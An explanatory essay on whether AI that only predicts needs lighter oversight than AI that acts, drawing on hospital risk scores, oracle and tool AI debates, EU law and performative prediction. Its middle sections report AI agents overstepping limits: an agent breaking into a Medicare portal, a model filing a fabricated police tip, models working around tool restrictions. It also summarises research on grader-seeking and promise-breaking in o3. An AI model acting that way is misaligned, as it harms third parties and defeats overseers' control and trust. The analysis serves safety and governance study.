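# Does an AI that only predicts deserve lighter oversight than one that acts?

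## What is the difference between predicting, advising and acting?

Predictive artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses existing data to estimate something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will get worse. Other AI systems recommend actions, and a growing number carry out actions themselves. Many safety researchers and lawmakers consider predicting the safest of these functions and acting the most dangerous. This view underlies both proposals for an "oracle AI", a highly capable system that may only answer questions, and laws that set lighter requirements for software that informs a decision than for software that makes one.

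A predictor outputs a probability, score or forecast and takes no action itself. An adviser recommends a course of action to a person, who may refuse it. An agent takes steps in the world towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step.

### One patient, three versions of the software

For patients on ordinary wards who may be about to get worse, a hospital could install software that estimates each patient's risk of deterioration, software that recommends a move to intensive care, or software that books the bed and changes the drug orders.

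| | Predictor | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A risk score | "Move this patient to intensive care" | A booked bed and new drug orders |
| Who decides | Doctors and nurses | A doctor, starting from the suggestion | The software, within limits the hospital sets |
| How fast care changes | As fast as staff notice, confer and act | As fast as a doctor reads and agrees | Within seconds |
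| Who can refuse | Anyone on the team, by doing nothing | The doctor, by declining | Whoever notices in time to cancel |
| If nobody responds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The orders go through |

Hundreds of hospitals use a predictor of this kind, the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues studied it at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). Every 15 minutes, the model combines 31 measurements from the patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. When the score reaches 65, an alert prompts the nurse and the physician to confer, go through a checklist and consider preventive steps, without requiring any particular treatment.

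The researchers compared patients whose highest score fell just short of 65 with patients who just reached it, since the two groups should differ in little except the alert. For patients at the threshold, the alert cut the combined rate of emergency-team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by an estimated 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points), and deaths did not fall significantly. The study also tested the score together with the staff meeting, so the effect can't be attributed to the score alone. Still, software that recommended no treatment appears to have changed patients' outcomes.

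*Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that could form the core of an AI adviser. Once an early-warning score flags a ward patient, the models estimate the patient's need for each of ten treatments, including antimicrobials, fluids and a ventilator. Reviewers read the records of 2,480 hospital stays and marked the treatments that were, or would have been, lifesaving, and the models learned to predict those marks. Accuracy was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. The test used old records, and no doctor acted on the results.

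These models differ very little from a predictor, since each output is still a probability. The output works as advice because it concerns a treatment rather than a danger, and because the training data included the reviewers' judgments of what patients should have received. Pulick and colleagues note that without that review, the models could only have learned to copy existing practice.

Agents can also be narrow. Closed-loop systems for vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, read the patient's pressure and adjust the dose without waiting for anyone. Clinicians who adjust the dose by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a drop in pressure, according to the review *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*. Speed is the main reason to build such a system, but it also leaves no time for anyone to object to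 a dose change.

The same model may be used to predict, advise or act. At Stanford, a simple rule compares the score with 65 and sends a message. A programmer could make that rule send a bed request instead without changing the 31 inputs, the equation or the score, but the consequences of an error would be very different. When the hospital checked the threshold on its own patients, precision and recall were both 20%, so about four in five flags were false alarms, and the flag missed about four in five of the patients who deteriorated. A false alarm that leads to a short meeting is tolerable, but one that fills an intensive-care bed and alters a prescription could harm both the patient in the bed and the patient who needed it.

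Published scales divide this range into finer levels. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for clinical software. Between advice and delegated action, it places software that prepares a ready-to-run order but needs a clinician's informed approval for that patient before the order is released. The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at several levels at once.

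The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording the codes that American doctors use for billing, sorts "autonomous" software into three levels by the doctor's power to stop it. At the lowest level, a doctor must accept or reject each recommendation. At the second, the doctor gets a reasonable chance to cancel an action before it happens. At the third, the software starts treatment and continues unless a doctor steps in. The association calls even the lowest level "autonomous" because the software interprets the data with no doctor involved, so software can have that label without acting on its own.

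A hospital or a regulator can also move a system between predicting, advising and acting by changing only the human's role. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot, announced by Utah in January 2026, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians validating its work at first. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians, who work for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system is an adviser while a physician has to sign off, but without that step its recommendation becomes a renewed prescription, even in cases where the physician would have disagreed.

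### Three meanings of "only predicts"

Someone who calls a system a mere predictor may be describing the form of its output, how its developers trained it, or what they connected its output to. The Epic index fits the description fairly well in all three senses, because it produces a number, estimates the risk of defined medical events, and sends the number to staff who may ignore it. Many other systems fit in only some of these senses.

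The software behind a social-media feed typically outputs probabilities, such as the chance that a user will click on a post, so its output is as much a prediction as the hospital score. Ordinary code then sorts the posts by probability and fills the screen without an editor checking the estimates, so every estimate turns into an action at once. Developers may fit the model to records of past clicks, or they may use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list personalised content recommendations as one use of reinforcement learning. The output would be a list of click probabilities with either training method.

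Training complicates the case of chatbots. A chatbot produces text and may have no connection to anything except a reader. The language model inside it began as a predictor of human writing, and *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) holds that a model at that stage has no goals as a predictive model. Developers then usually train it further on human feedback, rewarding the answers that people approve of. If asked for a patient's risk of deterioration, the finished chatbot will give a percentage that looks just like a hospital score, although a tendency to give answers people approve of may have helped to shape it.

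Even a numerical forecast can reflect a preference. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain record deteriorate. A common training method, log likelihood, scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and under that method the best forecast is 20%. If the developers instead count each deteriorating patient double, perhaps because they fear missed cases more than false alarms, the average score becomes 2p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), where p is the true probability and q is the forecast. This score is highest at q = 2p/(1 + p), so for p = 0.2 the best forecast is about 33%. The output doesn't show which scoring method was used. Fornasiere and colleagues use a double-weighted classifier like this as an example of a system with a preference, though a mild one. The preference concerns which mistakes to make, and training on old records doesn't reward the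 model for changing what happens to a patient.

The connection can also change after training. A language model trained only to predict text becomes the core of an agent once a scaffold, meaning ordinary code around the model, gives it a goal to write about and runs the commands it writes. Human authors pursue goals, so a good imitation of their writing contains the steps towards those goals.

### Agency as a matter of degree

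Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, a research organisation trying to build a very capable predictor with no goals of its own. They break agency into three components, and each comes in degrees.

Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness.

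The scheme separates what a system connects to, which is a question of affordances, from how its developers trained it, which bears on goal-directedness. The form of the output is not a separate component, and matters only to the extent that a system can do less by producing a number than by using an email account. Intelligence is separate from affordances and goal-directedness. A predictor can be extremely capable, and a capable system can have little power. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* makes the second point about software that still needs a clinician's approval for every action.

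LawZero starts from the assumption that removing any one component greatly reduces the risk. A brilliant system with strong goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and if a system has vast affordances but no goals, nothing directs it to use them in any particular way. But almost every useful predictor has some affordances, because people read its output. At Stanford, readers with a checklist seem to have been enough to change patients' care. A system without goals can also do harm through error alone, as a bed-booking program would if four in five of its alarms were false. Removing goals therefore protects much less against a system that is wrong than against one that works towards the wrong end.

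### The definition in European law

The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's main law on the technology, includes both predictors and agents in its definition of an AI system. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence ...". A system that only predicts can meet the autonomy condition. In the European Commission's reading, which does not bind the courts, a system has enough independence even if a person supplies the input, as long as the system produces the output by itself.

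The same guidelines describe AI systems as "not passive" and distinguish advice from action by how the system's output is used. A recruitment system that suggests a candidate for humans to evaluate makes a recommendation, but the suggestion becomes a decision if the employer's software applies it automatically. The guidelines are less consistent about predictions. They rank the four outputs by human involvement and say that predictions need the least, but then describe decisions as involving no human intervention at all.

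Some forecasting software is too simple to meet the definition, such as a program that always predicts the historical average share price, which the European Commission excludes. The Commission also mentions logistic regression, the family of methods behind the Epic index, in a passage that excludes certain optimisation tools, but it is unclear how far that passage applies to a hospital risk score. Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself. The heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this status depends largely on the use the provider intends.

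### What oversight consists of

Oversight includes testing before release, permissions, monitoring during use, human review of particular outputs, audit afterwards, and liability for harm. A system can need a lot of one and little of another. A predictor needs testing before use as much as an agent does, because a bad score misleads whoever reads it. Stanford, for example, tested the Epic index on 6,232 of its own patients before relying on it. Permissions matter little for software that can only display a number, but they are central for an agent. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes that hospitals specify which actions the software may take alone, which need a clinician's confirmation, and which it must refer to a human.

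The timing of review also matters. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of medical AI, recommends review before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, and warns against a nominal check at the end. It also recommends audit logs, so that investigators can later reconstruct what an agent did.

Liability is the least settled part. A doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for it. It is unclear whether Doctronic would bear the same responsibility for a renewal in Utah, and the courts "have not worked that out", the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Doctronic says it has taken out malpractice insurance for its AI. Existing frameworks for clinical AI also do not clearly define how human oversight should grow as systems do more on their own, according to *A Futures Framework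 for Clinical AI Governance*.

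## Why would a system that only predicts be safer?

The argument that prediction is the safe use of AI developed years before chatbots, in a debate about how people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. The people who made it were thinking of a superintelligent system on a sealed-off computer, but most of their reasons also apply to a hospital risk score.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

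A superintelligent system would have great power over the future, and its goals might be flawed. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) notes that solving this problem in general has proved harder than expected, and examines a narrower design, an oracle AI that only answers questions. An oracle needs no robot, bank account or internet connection, so its owners can keep it on an isolated computer, restrict what it learns about them, and reset it between conversations so that it can't carry out a plan across many answers. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, because a clever enough system could use its answers to manipulate the people who read them.

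Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with three other designs. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for commands. A tool is software that isn't designed to pursue goals. Oracles are the easiest to confine, because their owners can cut every connection except the one that carries the answers, whereas a sovereign can't do its job in confinement. The owners can also put one question to several oracles and compare the replies, or ask only for answers that are hard to find but easy to check.

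Even in Bostrom's comparison, the oracle isn't the safest system when it comes to misuse. It gives great power to whoever asks the questions, and it offers little protection if that person is foolish or malicious. The designers of a sovereign could at least try to build in such protection, because nobody gives a sovereign orders once it is running.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a superintelligence research group. The idea went back to his discussions with the investor Jaan Tallinn, one of which GiveWell (2011) published. His example, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

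*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions, under which a tool and an agent differ very little. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then explains to a person what that action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions would score well, while the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought a tool had nothing that needed containing, unlike the oracles he had seen the Singularity Institute discuss, which had goals of their own and whose owners hoped to contain them by force.

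*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with a request to "prevent human suffering". The software might come up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases. If a person has to read the plans before anyone carries them out, they can reject the first. This works because the bad plan is short and obviously bad. A plan with ten thousand steps would need a summary, and the reader couldn't reject anything the summary left out.

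Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, doubted that an intelligent system could lack goals. The reference article *Oracle AI* summarises his argument: an oracle could believe many things, few of them correct, so some process must select the correct ones, and that process has correct belief as its goal. He is right that a predictor's training optimises something. But a system can select accurate beliefs without acting to make them true, which is all Karnofsky's case requires. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) later extended the approach from single tools to a range of AI services that do bounded tasks, again without one all-purpose agent.

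### What agents did in 2026

The case for lighter oversight rests on four claims. A predictor has few ways to act on the world, its developers don't train it to bring anything about, people can ignore its predictions, and they can catch its errors before they have any effect. Each claim can be true even if the others are false. Incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 show what can happen when a system lacks these protections.

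Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent had been asked to research medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails released by the government. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

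The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but he called the breach "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Hollingworth adds that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. A predictor given the same question would have returned an estimate of medical spending, perhaps a poor one, with no means of accessing the server.

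The second case involved no hacking. On 18 July, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The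 same text would have been an ordinary fabrication in a chat window, but it became a false police report because the model could submit the form.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

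These cases support the claim about affordances, but a system's owners can be wrong about what it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

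The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. The model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

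The protection comes from what the system is actually connected to, and an instruction or an assumption can't replace it. A predictor that can return only a number between 0 and 1 gives an engineer far fewer connections to get wrong than a language model that can run code.

The incidents are weaker evidence for the ranking as a whole. Most of them happened in tests or on internal systems, often with the usual safeguards off. They are also easier to notice than bad forecasts, because a break-in leaves traces on somebody else's server, while a forecast that leads a thousand people to slightly worse decisions may never be reported. A count of disclosed incidents would therefore make predictions look safer than they are.

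### What training rewards

Anthropic called most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence". Fortune reported that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Training that rewards completed tasks could plausibly produce this habit. The claim that a predictor isn't trained to bring anything about therefore matters separately from the claim about what actions it can take.

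In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), most of them from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined how reinforcement learning changes a model over time. They used four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run, in which the rewards came from an automated grader that scored the model's outputs. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training.

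It is normally hard to tell a model that does what its users want from one that does what its grader rewards, because the grader usually rewards what users want. The researchers separated the two by giving the model false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy got documents that reversed the two preferences. Let R₁ be the share of programs in which the first copy uses mainly single quotes, and R₂ the share for the second copy. The measure is then

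log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)].

A positive value means the model follows the grader. Quotation marks are useful here because neither style is more correct, so the model has no other reason to switch.

The team repeated this for three aspects of coding style and 14 sets of tasks, comparing the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. In every pairing, the average gap in the grader's favour was larger in the last version than in the first. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

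Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

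The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. It could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would score well.

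Højmark and colleagues caution that the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They also studied models that other researchers' training had taught to cheat on coding tests. The size of the effect varied widely between these models. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

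None of these models was a predictor, so the study doesn't show that predictors are free of the problem. A developer can train a forecasting model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that scores its forecasts. If the tendency comes from the training method, such a model could have it too, even if it outputs only probabilities. The study therefore supports lighter oversight only for systems whose training never rewarded them for results in the world, not for all predictors.

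### Refusing an answer and catching an error

The Medicare agent acted about twelve weeks before anyone in Australia could object. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, but the message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it.

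Searching for such actions afterwards takes a lot of work and can miss some. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of security tests and found three of its four break-ins. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, in records the first scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look.

Developers can do most of the checking on a predictor before anybody depends on it, by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes in old records, as Stanford did with its hospital score. A nurse who doubts an alert can also examine the patient before acting on it. This is probably the strongest practical reason for lighter oversight during use, because the time between an answer and an action lets people correct mistakes easily.

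People can ignore a forecast at any time, but they have less chance to catch a wrong one than it seems, because that requires some other source of information. The Stanford score missed most of the patients who deteriorated, and nurses had no alert to question for those patients. Testing on old records can also mislead. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Such a model can score well on records from familiar hospitals and fail at a new one.

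### When the answer itself is dangerous

Even an accurate answer can do harm if the person who receives it wants to cause harm. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, best known for arguing that agents will outcompete tools, also notes that people could misuse even a safe and successfully confined oracle.

A very capable predictor could help a criminal attack a server, such as the Medicare portal's, even if it couldn't send messages itself. The criminal could ask it for the probability that each of thousands of messages would make the server run commands, sort the messages by probability and send the most promising one. The predictor would have done the hard part of the attack, since the sorting needs only ordinary code.

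Three of the four claims give almost no protection here. The attacker supplies the goal, even if nobody trained the predictor to bring anything about. Only the attacker is in a position to ignore the answer, since the portal's owners don't know that anyone has asked. Catching errors doesn't help because the dangerous answer is the correct one, and greater accuracy makes the predictor more useful to the attacker.

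A system that only predicts is partly safer because somebody still has to act on its answer. How much safer depends on how much work remains. Exploiting a software flaw may take only a few minutes of typing. Making a chemical or biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which an answer can make easier to get but can't provide.

Developers already take precautions against dangerous answers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards against using the model to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also tightened security against theft of the model. It took both steps before establishing that the model was capable enough to require them. Direct evidence about pure predictors is scarcer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that later Claude models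 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests, but in settings where the models could operate a computer.

If a predictor has dangerous knowledge, limits on what it may do by itself are mostly irrelevant. Oversight has to cover who may question it, which questions it will answer, and how well the developer protects it from theft. In these areas, a highly capable predictor could need much stricter control than an agent that can only book meeting rooms.

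### When millions rely on the answer

Wide use also weakens the case that a system that only predicts is safer, because the person who can ignore a prediction is often not the person it affects. A driver who distrusts Google Maps can take another road. But if most drivers in a town use the same app, its estimates influence which streets fill with traffic, and the people who live on those streets can't opt out.

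A widely read forecast can do harm even if most readers ignore it. If ten million people see it and 95% of them ignore it, half a million people still act on the same information. Some of their mistakes would cancel out if they relied on many different advisers, but when they all rely on one model, they make the same mistake together. Readers also give a predictor a way to affect the world, so it gains power as its audience grows, even if nobody changes the model or its output.

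A large audience doesn't always make forecasts dangerous. Hundreds of millions of people rely on weather forecasts with little trouble, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain and anyone can check it the next day. A bigger audience also means more people to notice errors. But people's reactions to a forecast of a bank failure or an election result may change the outcome. Old records are then a poorer test of the model, because they come from a time when fewer people were reacting to it.

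The claim about training holds up best when many people rely on the system. If training never rewarded the system for the effects of its answers, it gave the system no reason to exploit a large audience. The system's errors still spread, but training hasn't biased them toward a particular outcome. If training rewarded those effects even slightly, a large audience would give the system more opportunities to produce them.

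### The premises that remain open

Whether a predictor deserves lighter oversight depends on several facts that the 2026 incidents can't establish, including how much forecasts change events. If the effect is usually tiny, a predictor's readers add little to its power, and the weather forecast is a fair model for most cases. If the effect is large, a predictor can have a great deal of influence even when it can take few actions itself.

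Another question is whether scoring a system for accuracy can teach it to make its forecasts come true. If it can, the claim about training fails unless developers can prevent this. Designs such as LawZero's Scientist AI and the "counterfactual oracle", which is scored only on answers that nobody reads, are meant to prevent it. The claim also assumes that a predictor still only predicts after customers connect it to other software.

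Being able to refuse a prediction or catch its errors helps only if doctors, judges and loan officers disagree with a score when they have good reason to. If they accept nearly every score, the delay between prediction and action doesn't protect anyone.

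## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, though many of his contemporaries expected new statistical methods to make this possible. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he thought any authoritative, widely read forecast would lead people to act differently, which would change the outcome.

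Researchers call a prediction "performative" if it affects its own outcome. Such a prediction can make itself come true (self-fulfilling) or false (self-defeating). For example, when a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic app's report of a quiet road can be self-defeating, because drivers switch to that road until it is busy.

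The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They line up to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank really can't pay. Merton contrasts this with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict.

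Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. Whoever made the prophecy can then cite events as proof that they were right all along. In Merton's main example, which was real, white American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion closed off most other jobs, so many Black workers took the ones that employers offered during strikes. Merton's evidence that exclusion caused this is that strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had admitted Black workers. He gave no figures, and much else changed in those decades, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

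### A forecast that allows for its own effect

A forecaster who ignores the public's reaction to a forecast will often be wrong, but one who allows for it may still be right. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this argument about prices in reply to Morgenstern, and Herbert Simon replied to him with the same argument about elections.

Suppose a candidate would get 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Suppose also that a published lead makes some supporters stay at home, so the candidate's vote falls by half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 56%, the candidate gets 53% and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 54%, the candidate loses two points and gets 54%, as forecast.

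A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point. If R(x) is the outcome that follows a published forecast x, a fixed point is a value where R(x) = x. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and R never jumps. Since R(0) can't be less than 0 and R(1) can't be more than 1, the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal line where outcome equals forecast, and ends on or below it. The graph has to meet the line somewhere, so at least one correct forecast exists.

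The proof doesn't show how to find that forecast, and its assumptions can fail. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty, in which a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Reactions to a forecast can also change abruptly, as when hospital staff respond to an alert sent at a fixed threshold. Suppose that 40% of a group of ward patients deteriorate without an alert and 20% with one, and that the software sends an alert whenever it forecasts a risk of 30% or more. No forecast for this group can be correct, because a forecast of 30% or more triggers an alert that lowers the risk to 20%, while a lower forecast triggers no alert and leaves the risk at 40%.

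### When a trained model makes the forecasts

Developers usually train a predictive model as if it couldn't affect the source of its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, a bank considers a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model with those settings. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its average error in use is the performative risk:

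PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model's settings affect its performative risk through both its forecasts and the world in which those forecasts are tested. A model can therefore be good in two senses. It is performatively optimal if no other settings give a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other settings would do better on the data that its own use produces, so a developer who retrains it on that data gets the same model back.

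Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 62% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point.

| Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| 66% (stable) | 66% | 0.2244 |
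| 74% (optimal) | 68% | 0.2212 |

The stable forecast is right, while the optimal forecast is six points too high but has the lowest average error, because exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. More generally, suppose the chance of heads is μ points above 50% after a forecast of 50%, and each extra point of forecast raises that chance by ε points. The stable forecast is then μ/(1 − ε) points above 50% and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) points above it, so the two are equal only if the forecast has no effect.

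Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways for a model to be good at prediction. It can learn the patterns that already exist, or it can steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Stability involves only the first, since it takes the data that results from the model's use as given. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

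In the coin example, repeated retraining moves the forecast towards the stable value of 66%. A developer who starts at 50% and always adopts the latest observed frequency will forecast 62%, then 65%, then 65.75%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if the error measure is suitably smooth and curved, and if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Without these conditions, it may never settle. On the imaginary ward, retraining would alternate between forecasts of 40% and 20% forever.

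### One bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, return to the bank run. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

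The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once published. Published forecasts between 10% and 60% are too high. For example, a forecast of 50% produces a risk of 47.6%. Those between 60% and 90% are too low, and a forecast of 70% produces a risk of 71.8%.

Suppose the forecaster is honest and keeps correcting itself. It publishes a probability, works out what the probability became as a result, and publishes that next. To do this, it would need data on many similar banks or a good model of its readers.

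| Corrections made | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 65% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| 10 | 22% | 83% |
| 15 | 10% | 89% |

Repeated corrections move any forecast that starts below 60% to 10% and any that starts above 60% to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% would stay there, but each correction increases a small departure from it by about 22%. Near 10% and 90%, each correction shrinks the remaining error.

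The starting number, which might come from old data or a programmer's default setting, determines whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail, even though the forecaster is honest and has no goal. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of procedure potentially safer than one that picks the forecast with the best expected score, since a system that maximises its score could prefer one fixed point to another. That advantage is real, but it doesn't protect the depositors of a bank whose forecast happened to start at 65%. Training that never rewards a predictor for its effects removes a motive to cause a bank run, but the predictor's forecasts can still cause one.

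The formula is invented, and it assumes a strong reaction to the forecast. Around 60%, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by more than one. If the effect were always smaller than that, there would be only one fixed point, and the starting forecast wouldn't matter in the long run.

### Accurate forecasts under any feedback

The 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast can exist, but not how to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method that works however people react, even if their reactions change abruptly at a threshold. The forecaster doesn't need to know in advance how they will react.

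The forecasts are valid in the sense of being calibrated, so among cases given a 30% chance, the event happens about 30% of the time. Perdomo's method can also ensure this within many subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. It treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Researchers already had algorithms that keep the errors balanced over many rounds against such an opponent, and real people are no harder to predict than this opponent. After n rounds, the method randomly picks one of the rules it has used so far for each new case. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

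Randomizing the forecasts solves the problem on the imaginary ward. The software could forecast 29.9% for half the patients, chosen at random, and 30% for the other half. The first half get no alert, and 40% of them deteriorate. The second half get an alert, and 20% of them deteriorate. Overall, 30% of the patients deteriorate, almost exactly as forecast. The errors are visible only if someone checks the 29.9% and 30% forecasts separately.

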